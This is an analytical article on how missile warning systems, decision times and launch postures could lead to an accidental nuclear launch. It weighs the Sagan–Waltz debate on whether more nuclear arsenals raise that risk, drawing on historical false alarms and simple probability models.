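# Accidental nuclear launch from misread and misattributed missile warnings, and how the number of nuclear arsenals affects the risk

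## How a missile warning turns into a launch decision

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and two of them, the United States and Russia, keep many of their missiles ready to fire within minutes of a warning of an attack. The warning can be wrong because nobody has launched anything, or because a real missile comes from another country or is heading somewhere else. A government that fired in response to a mistaken warning would start a nuclear war by accident. Analysts disagree about whether that danger grows as more states build independent arsenals, and much of the disagreement is about what a government can learn from its sensors and how long it has to check them.

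### What satellites and radars detect

A ballistic missile burns its engines only for the first few minutes of flight, called the boost phase, then coasts through space until its warheads fall back into the atmosphere. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the exhaust while the engines burn. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, write that American satellites detect a launch within minutes. According to US Defense Department figures reported by Kristensen and Korda (2026) in *World nuclear forces*, China's newer satellites detect a launch within 90 seconds, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. The exhaust plume disappears when the engines shut down. By then the satellite has located the launch site, but analysts must use only the first part of the flight to estimate where the missile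 will come down.

Radars detect the missile later, because the Earth's curvature hides a distant missile until it climbs above the radar's horizon. From then on the radar can follow the missile whether or not its engines are burning, and computers predict from its track where it will land. The United States has warning radars along the likely approaches, in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom. The first American network of this type, which entered service in the early 1960s, gave about fifteen minutes' warning of an attack by intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs, land-based missiles with a range above 5,500 km), according to the National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental group that publishes declassified records.

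Infrared satellites and radars both raise alarms for harmless reasons, but not the same ones. Barrett points out in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND Corporation paper, that sunlight on high cloud or a fire at a gas field can resemble missile exhaust to an infrared satellite. Neither would set off a radar. But a radar can mistake the rising moon for a missile attack, as happened in 1960, Knox (2025) recalls in *Five Things to Know Before Watching A House of Dynamite*. The United States therefore requires confirmation from two kinds of sensor, a rule officials call "dual phenomenology". The official definition, in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), requires "two independent information sources using different physical principles", such as radar and infrared satellites.

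The value of the rule comes from multiplying small probabilities. Suppose, using invented figures, that the satellites and the radars each produce a false report in one of every 10,000 ten-minute periods. Each network would then give about five false reports a year. If the two networks' errors have unrelated causes, both would err in the same period only once in 100 million periods, or about once in 1,900 years.

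That calculation fails when the causes are related, and Barrett describes two ways this can happen. One is a fault in the computers or communication lines behind the sensors, as when a failed chip in 1980 produced reports of missiles that did not exist. Officers can often expose such a fault by contacting the sensor sites directly. In 1979 a training tape put a simulated Soviet attack on the screens of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses warnings, but the radar sites reported tracking nothing, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The other is a real missile fired for some other purpose. Satellites and radars would both correctly detect it, so their agreement would not correct a mistake about who fired it or whom it will hit.

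### From first detection to a presidential order

A Russian ICBM attack on American missile silos would take about 30 minutes to arrive. In the first few minutes, satellites would detect the exhaust plumes, and analysts would start to work out how many missiles were in the air and where they came from. They would also consider whether an attack made sense given the international situation. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019), a study that Congress required, treats this human judgement as a separate check, alongside two-sensor confirmation and the conference calls that follow.

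The calls escalate in stages. Duty officers and advisers confer first, and the president joins only for the most serious warnings. Participants can end the call at any stage if they conclude that the warning is false. In Cold War records, two of the lower stages are called the missile display conference and the threat assessment conference. In one false alert on file at the National Security Archive, a duty officer at the Pentagon's command centre opened a missile display conference, the screens then showed 220 ICBMs, and the call moved up to a threat assessment conference. NORAD reported that there was no attack, because the warning sensors had registered nothing. By then Pacific Command had ordered its airborne command post to take off, solely because the second conference had begun. Commanders take such steps before a warning is confirmed, on data they know to be ambiguous, so that their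 forces survive if it proves true.

Based on the fifteen-minute figure from the 1960s, radar would confirm an ICBM attack about halfway through the missiles' flight. If the warning still stands, the president joins an emergency call. The defense secretary and the most senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, present the assessment and the options. A military aide carries the prepared war plans in a satchel called the "football". The president may pick one of these plans or, if there is time, ask for another. He then proves his identity with codes from a card and gives the order to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which directs the nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service explains that he needs nobody's agreement and that neither the military nor Congress can overrule him. Lewis notes in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* that no order can call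 the missiles back after launch.

A 1975 RAND study released by the National Security Archive estimated that Minuteman missiles, the American ICBMs, would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. To get them out of their silos before the warheads arrived, the president would have to decide by about the 23rd minute, some eight minutes after radar confirmation at the 15th. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who allow the president less than 10 minutes, and Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, put it at 10 at most in The Japan Times (2017). Lewis estimates two or three. These estimates conflict less than they appear to, because the longer ones include the time the president spends being briefed, while Lewis counts only the time left to weigh the choice.

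Submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) fired from close to the American coast could arrive in only 10 to 15 minutes. Subtracting the same seven minutes for the launch leaves three to eight minutes for detection, assessment, conference and decision together. Chambers and colleagues regard an attack aimed at the national leadership as the most worrying threat to decision time, and a short flight from the sea would suit such an attack.

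They also object to the usual picture of the process as a fixed sequence that ends in a launch. A president can always wait, and in most crises advisers would move back and forth between assessing the situation and drawing up responses. In their view, the pressure to fire within minutes would be high only if a massive strike seemed likely to destroy the American land-based force. If a handful of missiles were on their way, hundreds of ICBMs would survive, along with the submarines at sea. A stray missile from a small arsenal would not ordinarily look like a massive strike, so the president would not face the same pressure to fire quickly.

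### Three launch postures and a disputed term

Whether the time available for a decision matters depends on when a government plans to launch. Under launch on warning, it launches on sensor data alone, before any warhead has exploded. Launch under attack, in the strict sense, means launching after the first explosions have been confirmed but while the attack is still arriving. A government that rides out an attack waits until it ends, then retaliates with whatever forces survive.

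American officials who speak of "launch under attack" usually mean "launch on warning", but usage of the two terms varies. The National Security Archive notes that during the Cold War the Joint Chiefs of Staff used both terms for firing after sensors had detected an attack but before the first warhead landed. The Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and ICBMs, reserved "launch under attack" for a delayed response by commanders who had waited for confirmation. Barrett separates the two by the amount of evidence required, with launch under attack needing reports from more independent sensors. Lewis uses "launch under attack" for firing before the incoming missiles hit anything. Chambers and colleagues replaced both terms with "employ before destruction".

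The option to launch on warning exists because a missile in a silo can escape an attack only by being fired, whereas a submarine on patrol is hard to find and a bomber can take off. The United States added the option to its war plans in the late 1970s, and successive administrations have maintained that they do not rely on it. President Reagan signed a directive under which the country would not depend irrevocably on launch on warning but would leave Soviet planners very unsure how it would respond. According to one witness, Robert McNamara, secretary of defense in the 1960s, had told a general that the country would never launch on warning while he held the post, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to make sure that enough survived.

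### Three different errors

A false alarm is a warning of a missile attack that nobody has launched. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* records one from 3 October 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, registered an object in space as a submarine-launched missile and officers convened a threat assessment conference.

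Misattribution means assigning a real or apparent launch to the wrong country. At the start of the film *A House of Dynamite* (2025), which Knox discusses, American sensors detect a missile over the Pacific that will hit the central United States in under 20 minutes, and nobody can be sure where it came from. A president who retaliated based on a wrong guess would strike a country that had not launched a missile.

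A country misreads a missile's target when it correctly identifies who launched the missile but wrongly believes the missile is heading toward it. This nearly happened during the Cold War, when American sensors detected two Soviet missiles launched from a site in the Kurile Islands. Launches from there were not unusual, but the "fan" of possible paths for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a record at the National Security Archive, officers called a threat assessment conference and ended it five minutes later, after determining that both missiles had landed in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory.

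The three errors call for different remedies. Better sensors, and more kinds of them, reduce false alarms. A longer radar track often corrects a misread target, provided that the government waits for it. Misattribution may not clear up before impact. It is also the only one of the three errors that requires a third nuclear-armed country, because if there were only two, an ICBM arriving in one would almost certainly have come from the other.

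### Missing an attack and believing a false one

No warning system can be set to eliminate both false alarms and missed attacks. If operators require little evidence, they will raise many false alarms, but if they require a great deal, they may miss a real attack or confirm it too late. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) model this as a repeated choice between sounding the alert and waiting for more information, which improves the evidence but leaves less time to respond. They applied the model to Pearl Harbor rather than missile sensors, but its structure also fits missile warning.

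A simple model compares the expected harm of launching with that of holding back. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the attack is real. Let *M* be the harm from failing to launch in time against a real attack, and *F* the harm from launching against a false one. Launching does less expected harm only if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If the two harms are equal, a probability just above one half is enough. If a mistaken launch is nine times as bad as failing to launch against a real attack, the government should be more than 90 per cent sure that the attack is real before launching.

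*F* is a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened. *M* is only the extra loss from retaliating later with fewer missiles. It excludes the damage from the enemy's warheads, which will land whether or not the victim launches before they arrive. For a country with submarines safely at sea, *M* may be modest. William Odom, a White House military aide, argued against the option in 1979 on the related ground that missiles launched under attack would hit "empty Soviet silos". Defenders of prompt launch argue that its value lies in deterring a real attack, because an enemy who expects the silos to be empty when his warheads arrive has less reason to attack. That benefit would not show up in a calculation made after the alarm has sounded.

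The probability *p* depends on the prior chance of an attack as well as on the sensors. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack after a signal equal the odds before it multiplied by how many times more likely the signal is during a real attack than without one. On a quiet day, when the prior chance of attack might be one in a million, a signal 1,000 times more likely in a real attack raises that chance to about one in a thousand, and any sensible officer would wait. In a severe crisis, with a prior chance of one in a hundred, the same signal raises it to about 91 per cent. That exceeds the 90 per cent threshold, even though about one such warning in eleven would be false. Analysts judge a warning against the international situation, which screens out errors in peacetime but offers much less protection in a crisis. Barrett adds that minor alarms, which operators would normally clear up at a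 low level, may in a crisis still be unresolved when leaders have to decide.

The absence of a signal is also evidence. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's reconstruction, the Japanese fleet's radio silence before Pearl Harbor carried a good deal of information, but analysts misread it at the time. Similarly, radars that detect nothing can discredit a satellite report, but only after enough minutes have passed for real missiles to climb above the horizon.

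The decision was easier with bombers, which a commander could send up on a doubtful warning and recall later. Planners at the US National Security Council noted this during the "missile gap" debate around 1960, and they questioned whether anyone should fire missiles, which cannot be recalled, on the basis of a warning system alone. Cortino and Murphy describe the standard for American nuclear command as "always/never", meaning the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never go off without that order. A mistaken launch on warning would meet both requirements, since the president would have ordered it.

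### The nine arsenals

The United States and Russia hold about 83 per cent of the 9,745 warheads that Kristensen and Korda count in military stockpiles in January 2026. They also own nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert, while France and the United Kingdom have a smaller number. The United States and Russia both have warning satellites and long-range radars, and both rely on two sensors to confirm an attack. China is developing a similar system. The US Defense Department says China has at least three warning satellites, and large radars that can probably corroborate their alerts, but that the system is still under development.

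In the table, "unconfirmed" means that the evidence here does not settle whether a state has that kind of sensor. All warhead figures are Kristensen and Korda's estimates, and the total inventory includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| State | Military stockpile, January 2026 | Total inventory | Warning satellites | Long-range warning radars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 | Yes | Yes |
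| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 | Yes | Yes |
| China | 620 | 620 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 290 | 370 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | Unconfirmed | Hosts a US radar |
| India | 190 | 190 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

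## The view that every added arsenal raises the risk

In 1962 only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had nuclear weapons, compared with nine states today. Strategists already called the trouble they expected from new nuclear states the "Nth country problem", with N standing for whichever country came next. They worried that a reckless government would acquire the weapons, and that even careful governments would be more likely to blunder into war if more of them had the weapons.

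In *Some Problems in the Near Future* (1962), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn expected accidental war to become more likely because there would be more missiles and "many more organizations in existence, each with different standards of training". Some of these organizations would misunderstand orders or let discipline slip. Kahn also saw that if several countries had missile submarines, a government that lost two cities to a submarine attack might not know whom to blame or how to respond. Having an obvious suspect might make matters worse, since another country could then attack and expect the suspect to be blamed. *Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay in Time, retold the plot of a novel with a similar idea, in which bombs smuggled in by China lead the United States and Russia to destroy each other.

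Kahn did not think every mistake would escalate, and he expected small accidents to push governments into reform. He guessed that the existing order might last thirty or forty years before it broke down. More than sixty years have passed without a nuclear war, which counts against his timing. But he was picturing a world in which even a quarrel over fishing rights could involve a nuclear warning shot, and nuclear weapons have spread far less widely than he imagined.

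### Why careful governments have careless organisations

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, developed this worry into a theory, first in his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and then in his half of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate with Kenneth Waltz. Waltz argues that new nuclear states will look after their weapons because they have every incentive to. Sagan replies that wanting safety is not enough, because governments act through large organisations, which follow routines, overlook much of what happens around them and contain units with competing aims.

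Sagan builds on *Normal Accidents*, in which Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, the parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily understand. In a tightly coupled system, the steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, leaving little slack in which to catch an error. A university is complex but not tightly coupled, so there is usually time to fix a mistake in its timetable. A force that launches on warning has many sensors, computers and command posts, and only minutes to resolve a contradiction between them.

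Sagan argues that backups, the usual protection against failure, can themselves cause failures. Alan Phillips's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War*, which relies on Sagan's book where accounts differ, describes backup lines that failed together. In November 1961, the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command lost contact with NORAD and all three long-range warning radar sites at once. The lines were supposed to be independent, but they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. Bomber crews across the United States started their engines. The alarm ended after a B-52 flying near the radar base at Thule, Greenland, reached the radar sites by radio and reported that there had been no attack.

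Keeping a bomber near Thule therefore looked like a sensible precaution. NORAD already had sensors at the base to report a nuclear explosion, but Strategic Air Command wanted a source of warning under its own control, so it sent bombers carrying nuclear weapons. In January 1968 one of them caught fire, the crew bailed out, and the plane crashed on the ice seven miles offshore. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off but did not cause a nuclear explosion. Phillips says the bomb design of the time could not guarantee that outcome. A nuclear explosion would have triggered the sensors and silenced both the base and the bomber, as a Soviet attack would have. This would have been a much more convincing false alarm than the one the bomber flights had cleared up earlier. According to Sagan, nobody at the Pentagon or Strategic Air Command had imagined this possibility.

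Sagan thinks organisations learn poorly from such incidents, because senior officers find it easier to blame an operator than to change a procedure, and operators who expect blame keep quiet. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, officers at a base in Montana rigged their missiles so that they could launch them independently. Someone altered the evidence during the investigation to keep higher authorities from finding out. In the same month, a test tape led radar operators to report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. An exercise tape later caused the NORAD false alarm of 1979, and according to Phillips, officials built a separate site for running such tapes only after that. The military did respond to at least one incident, ordering that radar sites be told about tests in advance after an American test launch briefly worried an American radar crew in October 1962.

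Sagan also expects armed forces to choose more missiles over shelters to protect them. US Navy leaders did not want ballistic missile submarines, the least vulnerable American nuclear force, and the programme's supporters had to seek backing from a committee of civilian outsiders. Vulnerable weapons make false alarms more dangerous because a state that could lose its weapons by waiting has reason to launch on weaker evidence.

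All this evidence comes from the United States, which Sagan considers a hard test of his theory because its military is highly professional and under strong civilian control. If the American military had these problems, he argues, newer nuclear states will have worse ones. They often develop weapons in secret, which shields bad practice from criticism, and some cannot afford good safety devices. Those with neighbouring rivals also have very short warning times from the outset. The United States and the Soviet Union had hours to check a warning in the bomber era and about thirty minutes in the 1960s, and faced warnings of under ten minutes only after long experience.

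A leader who fears being killed in a first strike may also let subordinates decide when to fire. Sagan's example is Iraq in 1990 and 1991, when Saddam Hussein told commanders to launch chemical and biological weapons at Israel if they believed that a nuclear weapon had hit Baghdad. They could have concluded this just from losing contact with the capital. In January 1991 American aircraft blew up an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the explosion was so large that Soviet and Israeli officials, who had satellite data on it, asked Washington whether it was nuclear. An Iraqi commander could hardly have asked Washington. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and its commanders never launched the chemical or biological ones, so the case shows only that a leader may delegate in this way and that such a mistake is easy to make.

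The American arsenal had a professional staff, but it was also enormous and on constant alert, so it had much of the complexity and tight coupling that Perrow blames for accidents. A few dozen weapons stored in pieces have much less of both, which weakens the comparison with the United States. Sagan partly concedes this. He expects safety problems to stay largely dormant until a state deploys assembled weapons, and he advises the United States and Russia to copy the small arsenals that keep components apart. His theory therefore implies that an added arsenal is dangerous mainly if its owner keeps it ready to fire.

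He nevertheless said the newer states' good safety record was probably "only the lull before the storm". A 2009 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk called the debate unfair because Sagan needs to be right only once, while Waltz must be right every time. This asymmetry is a good reason for caution, but it also means that no number of safe years could refute Sagan.

### The always/never dilemma

The two halves of the "always/never" standard conflict. *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* (Arceneaux 2021) explains that "always" requires weapons and communications that survive an attack, while "never" requires barriers against accidents and against officers who act without permission. Each barrier takes time to remove. Under assertive control, political leaders keep both the authority to fire and physical control of the weapons, which makes misuse harder and retaliation slower. Under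 delegative control, commanders in the field hold usable weapons and can decide for themselves whether to fire. The arsenal is then harder to paralyse, but a frightened officer who is cut off from superiors may be the one who interprets the warning.

Peter Feaver's *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (winter 1992–93) set out what would lead a new nuclear state to keep tight control of its weapons or delegate it. Feaver relied on deduction because reliable data on such states were scarce. A small arsenal, a small territory and a nuclear-armed enemy all make a government want its weapons ready for rapid use, which favours delegation. Arceneaux and Feaver revised the argument in a chapter of Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022). They expect many newer states to keep tight control in peacetime and loosen it as a crisis begins. An enemy may then mistake the sudden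 movement of weapons for preparation to attack, just as civilian leaders are losing control of the military and false alarms are hardest to dismiss.

Bruce Blair (1993) argued in *The logic of accidental nuclear war* that both superpowers had command systems that were vulnerable to attack, relied on doubtful warnings and tended to delegate the authority to launch. He later extended this concern to all nine nuclear states, telling a conference in Austria that they were shortening launch times and dispersing their weapons more widely. He added that nobody really knew how likely nuclear use was.

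Older and richer nuclear states also delegate. Britain has done so throughout its nuclear history, according to Arceneaux and Feaver. The Royal Air Force's nuclear bombs had no electronic locks, and British missile submarines still carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case they lose contact with the government. *Rethinking Command & Control* (2015) still treated it as an open question whether new nuclear states behave as Feaver predicted. Arceneaux objects that the early theories applied lessons from the American Cold War experience to states with very different enemies, budgets and politics.

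### A system that nobody designed

Sagan and Feaver examine states individually. Paul Bracken (2019) argues in *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World* that national systems for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) also form a larger system, "not rationally designed by any one actor". Suppose one country disperses its missiles as a precaution. A rival detects the movement by satellite and raises its own alert level, which worries a third country outside the dispute. Each government may be responding sensibly to what it sees, but all of them end up closer to launching. Bracken thinks software is making such reactions increasingly automatic, and he compares the result to 1914, when leaders did not understand the system they were setting in motion. Acton argues in *Technology, Doctrine, and the Risk of Nuclear War* that in peacetime, too, weapons a state buys to counter one rival can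 alarm another, which may then build more of its own.

Leaders may not know what their own forces are doing. In 1961 officers assured Robert McNamara, the new defense secretary, that the American arsenal was safe and secure. He sent a junior assistant to check. According to Bracken, who spoke with both men, the assistant found inadequate locks on warheads and widespread violations of the rule that two people must be present. Bracken would bet, but has not shown, that the newer arsenals have the same gap between briefings and practice.

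Nine command systems have never been on high alert together, so the closest test is the Cuban missile crisis. Phillips reports that the head of British Bomber Command prolonged an exercise because of the crisis and then raised the alert level until his forces could launch in 15 minutes. Neither the prime minister nor the defence minister had authorised this. Phillips thinks Soviet intelligence would probably have taken it for part of a coordinated plan with the Americans. If he is right, a second Western arsenal made American intentions harder to read, even though Britain was a close ally with no wish for war.

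### The claim, link by link

Narang and Sagan write that having more nuclear states, some of them poor and inexperienced, "inherently increases the risk of use". For accidental launches, this combines several claims, some better supported than others.

- More states mean more launches to misread. Observation supports part of this: harmless launches have set off alarms, including the Soviet one from the Kurile Islands and the American test in October 1962. How many launches a new nuclear state adds depends on how often it tests missiles, and a state with only short-range ones adds little for distant radars to misread.

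- More governments are watching, so more of them can make a mistake. The Basra explosion shows that bystanders do pick up ambiguous events. But a state without warning satellites or radars cannot have a false alarm of the usual kind. Its danger is that it may rely on cruder signs, such as a flash or a dead line.

- More countries could be to blame for a missile of unknown origin. This is an argument from logic. None of the mishaps on Phillips's list involved assigning a missile to the wrong country, but nearly all of them are American and from the Cold War, when there was one overwhelming suspect.

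- Newer organisations make more mistakes. There is direct evidence for this within the United States. In October 1962 a radar station at Laredo, Texas, that had only just begun operating mistook a satellite for two missiles over Georgia. Extending the point to whole countries is an inference. Bracken argues that the superpowers learned caution from a series of early crises, and that newer nuclear states have barely started.

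- Each pair of rivals has fewer ways to check a warning with the other. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only in 1963, after the Cuban crisis. Matthew Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, reports that almost all dialogue between the United States and Russia has stopped and that there is no strategic dialogue with China. So the missing channels are a fact, but politics removed or blocked these ones. The argument about numbers is that nine states form 36 pairs, and every new state adds one with each existing member.

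For new arsenals to "inherently" raise the risk, at least one of these links must hold for every new arsenal. The one about blame comes closest, since any state that can reach a target becomes a possible suspect when something hits it. Even then, the added danger has to outweigh whatever the new weapons do to prevent war. In another chapter of *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, Caitlin Talmadge concludes that "more may be somewhat better, until it is much worse". She accepts that having several nuclear rivals slightly strengthens deterrence, because an attacker cannot predict who will join in, but she thinks the extra ways war could start unintentionally matter more.

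## The view that more arsenals need not raise the risk

In his 1981 paper *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better*, Kenneth Waltz argued that a slow spread of nuclear weapons would be better than a rapid spread or none at all. He wanted new countries to acquire them only now and then, because governments need time to learn to live with them. He found it odd that people expected new nuclear states to do what the existing ones had never done, and wrote that "a happy nuclear past leads many to expect an unhappy nuclear future."

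### How few weapons it takes

Waltz argues that governments are careless about going to war when they expect to win with few losses, as Britain and France did when they blundered into the Crimean War in the 1850s. A leader whose enemy has nuclear weapons has to ask whether his country would survive, and Waltz thinks a small doubt is enough to hold him back. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised that an air strike would destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but it would not guarantee destroying the rest. An attacker in that position risks losing cities to the missiles that survive.

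A deterrent can therefore be small. *The Common Sense of Small Nuclear Arsenals* (2016) gives the example of a state with 100 weapons that loses half of them to a surprise attack and can still strike back about 50 times. Waltz described a much smaller force, in which a minor nuclear state might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let its rivals guess that it has more.

Waltz set three requirements for such a force. Part of it must appear able to survive an attack, it must be safe from accidental and unauthorised use, and its survival "must not require early firing in response to what may be false alarms". He thought a small state could easily meet all three. In effect, he claims that *M*, the extra loss from retaliating late, is close to zero for a state that has hidden its weapons, so such a state should fire early only if it is almost certain that the attack is real.

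Waltz's critics agree that no government wants a nuclear war. *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* (Knopf, 2002) summarises their objection, which is that what happens can differ greatly from what leaders intend. A president's caution cannot stop a computer chip from failing or an operator from loading the wrong tape. It matters later, when somebody has to decide whether to believe the resulting report. Caution worked in the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when officers checked with the sensor sites and stood the forces down, but only because they had time to check and nobody below them could fire first. Waltz's argument is strongest for a state that has made sure it will have time to check.

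The two superpowers had far more weapons than Waltz thought they needed, yet they still prepared to fire quickly. In *Nuclear myths and political realities*, Waltz (1990) called nuclear weapons a tremendous force for peace and blamed the superpowers' excesses on "decades of fuzzy thinking". Critics ask why newer nuclear states should think more clearly. Knopf raises a more serious problem for Waltz by suggesting that the build-ups may have been rational. A government that fears deterrence could fail will want to destroy some of the enemy's weapons before they can be launched. Newer states would then want the same ability as soon as they could afford it.

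To reassure Americans who worried that a Soviet strike could destroy their ICBMs, Waltz pointed out that Soviet leaders could not rule out that the United States would launch on warning. That possibility may well deter an attack, but it is credible only if the United States keeps the option of launching on warning, and that option makes a false alarm dangerous.

### Easy to hide, easy to guard

Jordan Seng moved the argument from leaders to organisations. In *Less is More* (1997), he argued that minor nuclear states have simpler command systems than the superpowers and can wait out a doubtful warning because they protect their weapons by hiding and dispersing them. This answers part of Sagan's case, since many of the mishaps he collected began with equipment that a minor nuclear state is unlikely to own, such as a continental network of warning radars or a fleet of bombers on airborne alert.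 A country with 20 warheads also has fewer crews to train and fewer unexamined connections between systems.

But weapons that are easy to guard may be hard to hide. A government can watch 20 warheads closely in a single depot, where one enemy strike could destroy them all. If it spreads them out on 20 trucks, an enemy will struggle to find them, but each crew then has a nuclear weapon out of its superiors' sight. Waltz and Seng treat dispersal as the reason a small state can wait before responding. Press (2024) lists it with looser launch authority and higher alert among the steps that countries with vulnerable arsenals may take, and warns that these steps raise the risk of accidental or unauthorised use.

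Waltz had already argued that ten weapons are too few to cause serious problems of control. He added that the United States, the Soviet Union and China had all managed crude early forces while relations between them were at their most bitter. Narang (2020) is less reassuring, because a government has to decide when to remove the safeguards and leave whoever holds the weapons able to fire them. Electronic locks that require a code, called permissive action links, can delay a crew that wants to fire without permission, but they cannot be relied on to stop it indefinitely. A poorer state can use simpler measures, such as requiring several people to act together.

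Tight control also has a drawback, because an attack that killed the leaders could leave the whole force unable to fire. Kim Jong Un evidently takes this danger seriously. He has revised North Korea's nuclear doctrine to protect further against such "decapitation" strikes, according to *Navigating the New Nuclear Map*. Hiding the weapons does not remove the danger, because even a perfectly hidden missile deters nobody if the order to fire cannot reach it.

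Seng's argument therefore holds as long as a government trusts its hiding places and its communications. If a government loses that trust in a crisis, it has reason to loosen its control, as Arceneaux and Feaver expect many newer states to do.

### What a state without sensors cannot do

A state with no warning satellites or long-range radars cannot launch on a false reading from them, or misjudge the path of a distant missile that it never detects. If it plans to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on its own soil, a sensor fault cannot start a war. These conclusions follow from Waltz's requirements, although he did not draw them himself.

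This changes how much a new arsenal adds to the danger. Suppose that only the United States, Russia and China could launch on sensor data. Each could mistakenly fire at any of the other eight nuclear states, which makes 24 possible mistakes. A tenth nuclear state without sensors would add three, because each of the three could wrongly suspect it. If every nuclear state had sensors and was ready to act on them, nine states could make 72 such mistakes and a tenth would add 18. The count ignores geography and friendship (the United States is unlikely to suspect Britain), but it shows that the number of arsenals does not reliably indicate how many governments could launch on a false alarm.

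One limit of this protection is that it does not help a newcomer that others wrongly blame. Waltz wrote in 1981 that a nuclear-armed Libya would have to be cautious even in its rhetoric, because if someone attacked a third country anonymously, the victim might blame Libya and seize the chance to destroy it. He offered this as a reason to expect weak states to behave well, but he also admitted, in effect, that owning nuclear weapons can make an innocent country a target. Behaving quietly would not help that country if the victim had already decided it was guilty.

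The protection may also be temporary. China has already acquired warning sensors, and a government that worries about losing its missiles in a first strike has an obvious motive to do the same. Sensors can help a state dismiss a rumour of attack, but the state could also misread their data as a sign of one.

A state without sensors can still act on other evidence, such as an intercepted message or a spy's report that the enemy is preparing to fire. Knopf's argument about why a leader might strike first applies to such a state. Waltz wrote that the advantage of striking first is "insignificant" if the attacker loses half a dozen cities. Knopf answers that a leader who believes an attack is coming may see a choice between losing six cities and losing twelve.

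Suppose the enemy has twelve weapons, each able to destroy one city, and a first strike would destroy six of them. A leader who strikes loses six cities to retaliation, whether or not the report was true. A leader who waits loses twelve if it was true and none if it was false. If he counts only his own cities, he expects to lose fewer by striking once he thinks the report is more likely true than false. If the strike would destroy eight of the twelve weapons, the report needs only more than a one-in-three chance of being true.

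Those thresholds are alarmingly low, but they leave out the people the leader would kill in the other country, and they assume that he trusts his generals' estimate of what the strike would destroy. Waltz doubts that any sensible leader would. Still, the temptation to strike is greatest between small arsenals, the kind Waltz considers safest, because destroying half of an arsenal of thousands would save almost nothing. The temptation does not arise if the enemy's weapons are hidden well enough, so the risk depends heavily on whether small states can hide them.

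### Whether deterrence removes the dangerous moments

Waltz argues more broadly that nuclear weapons prevent wars. If he is right, the weapons might also prevent some of the crises in which governments find false alarms hardest to dismiss. Avoiding such crises could improve safety more than better radars would.

Supporters looked for evidence in the cases pessimists considered most dangerous. Knopf describes how David Karl compared the Soviet-Chinese border clashes of 1969 with later crises between India and Pakistan, all of which ended without full-scale war. Devin Hagerty went further, calling it an "ironclad law" that nuclear states do not fight wars with one another. Less than a year after his book appeared, India and Pakistan fought around the town of Kargil in Kashmir. At least 1,000 people died, which meets the usual threshold for a war in political science.

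Waltz then accepted that nuclear states may fight limited wars, but argued that fear of escalation would keep them limited. In the 1960s, Glenn Snyder had described the problem as the "stability-instability paradox", in which governments that trust nuclear weapons to rule out a big war may feel safer starting a small one. After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, the Indian defence minister said he was not worried about using conventional forces against militants in Pakistan, because Pakistan would be afraid to escalate. Pakistani officials had felt similarly confident because of their own weapons. Both countries reportedly put their nuclear forces on heightened alert in the crises after their 1998 tests. Deterrence may well have kept those crises from becoming large wars, but it did not prevent them, and a false alarm during one of them would have reached governments that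 were already expecting trouble.

Two rivals without nuclear weapons cannot start a nuclear war with each other by accident. Once both have them, an accidental war is possible, however careful they are. To lower the worldwide risk of an accidental launch, their arsenals would have to prevent crises that might otherwise have drawn in states that already had nuclear weapons. But Waltz expects the great powers to stay out of other countries' nuclear confrontations. If they do, preventing regional wars saves many lives but does little to prevent false alarms in Washington or Moscow. His argument therefore gives much more reason to expect fewer wars than fewer accidental launches.

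Waltz has a fair point that stopping a country from getting the bomb can itself lead to war. He argued in *Waltz Responds* that the only alternative to accepting North Korea's weapons would have been to attack its nuclear facilities, which he considered unacceptable. Sagan objected in *Sagan Responds* that Waltz had ignored terrorism, since further spread gives terrorists more chances to obtain a weapon. A terrorist bomb would be the kind of anonymous attack that Waltz's imagined Libya had reason to fear. There are also ways to stop the spread without force. Knopf notes that relations between Argentina and Brazil improved after they gave up the nuclear option, though other changes were under way at the same time.

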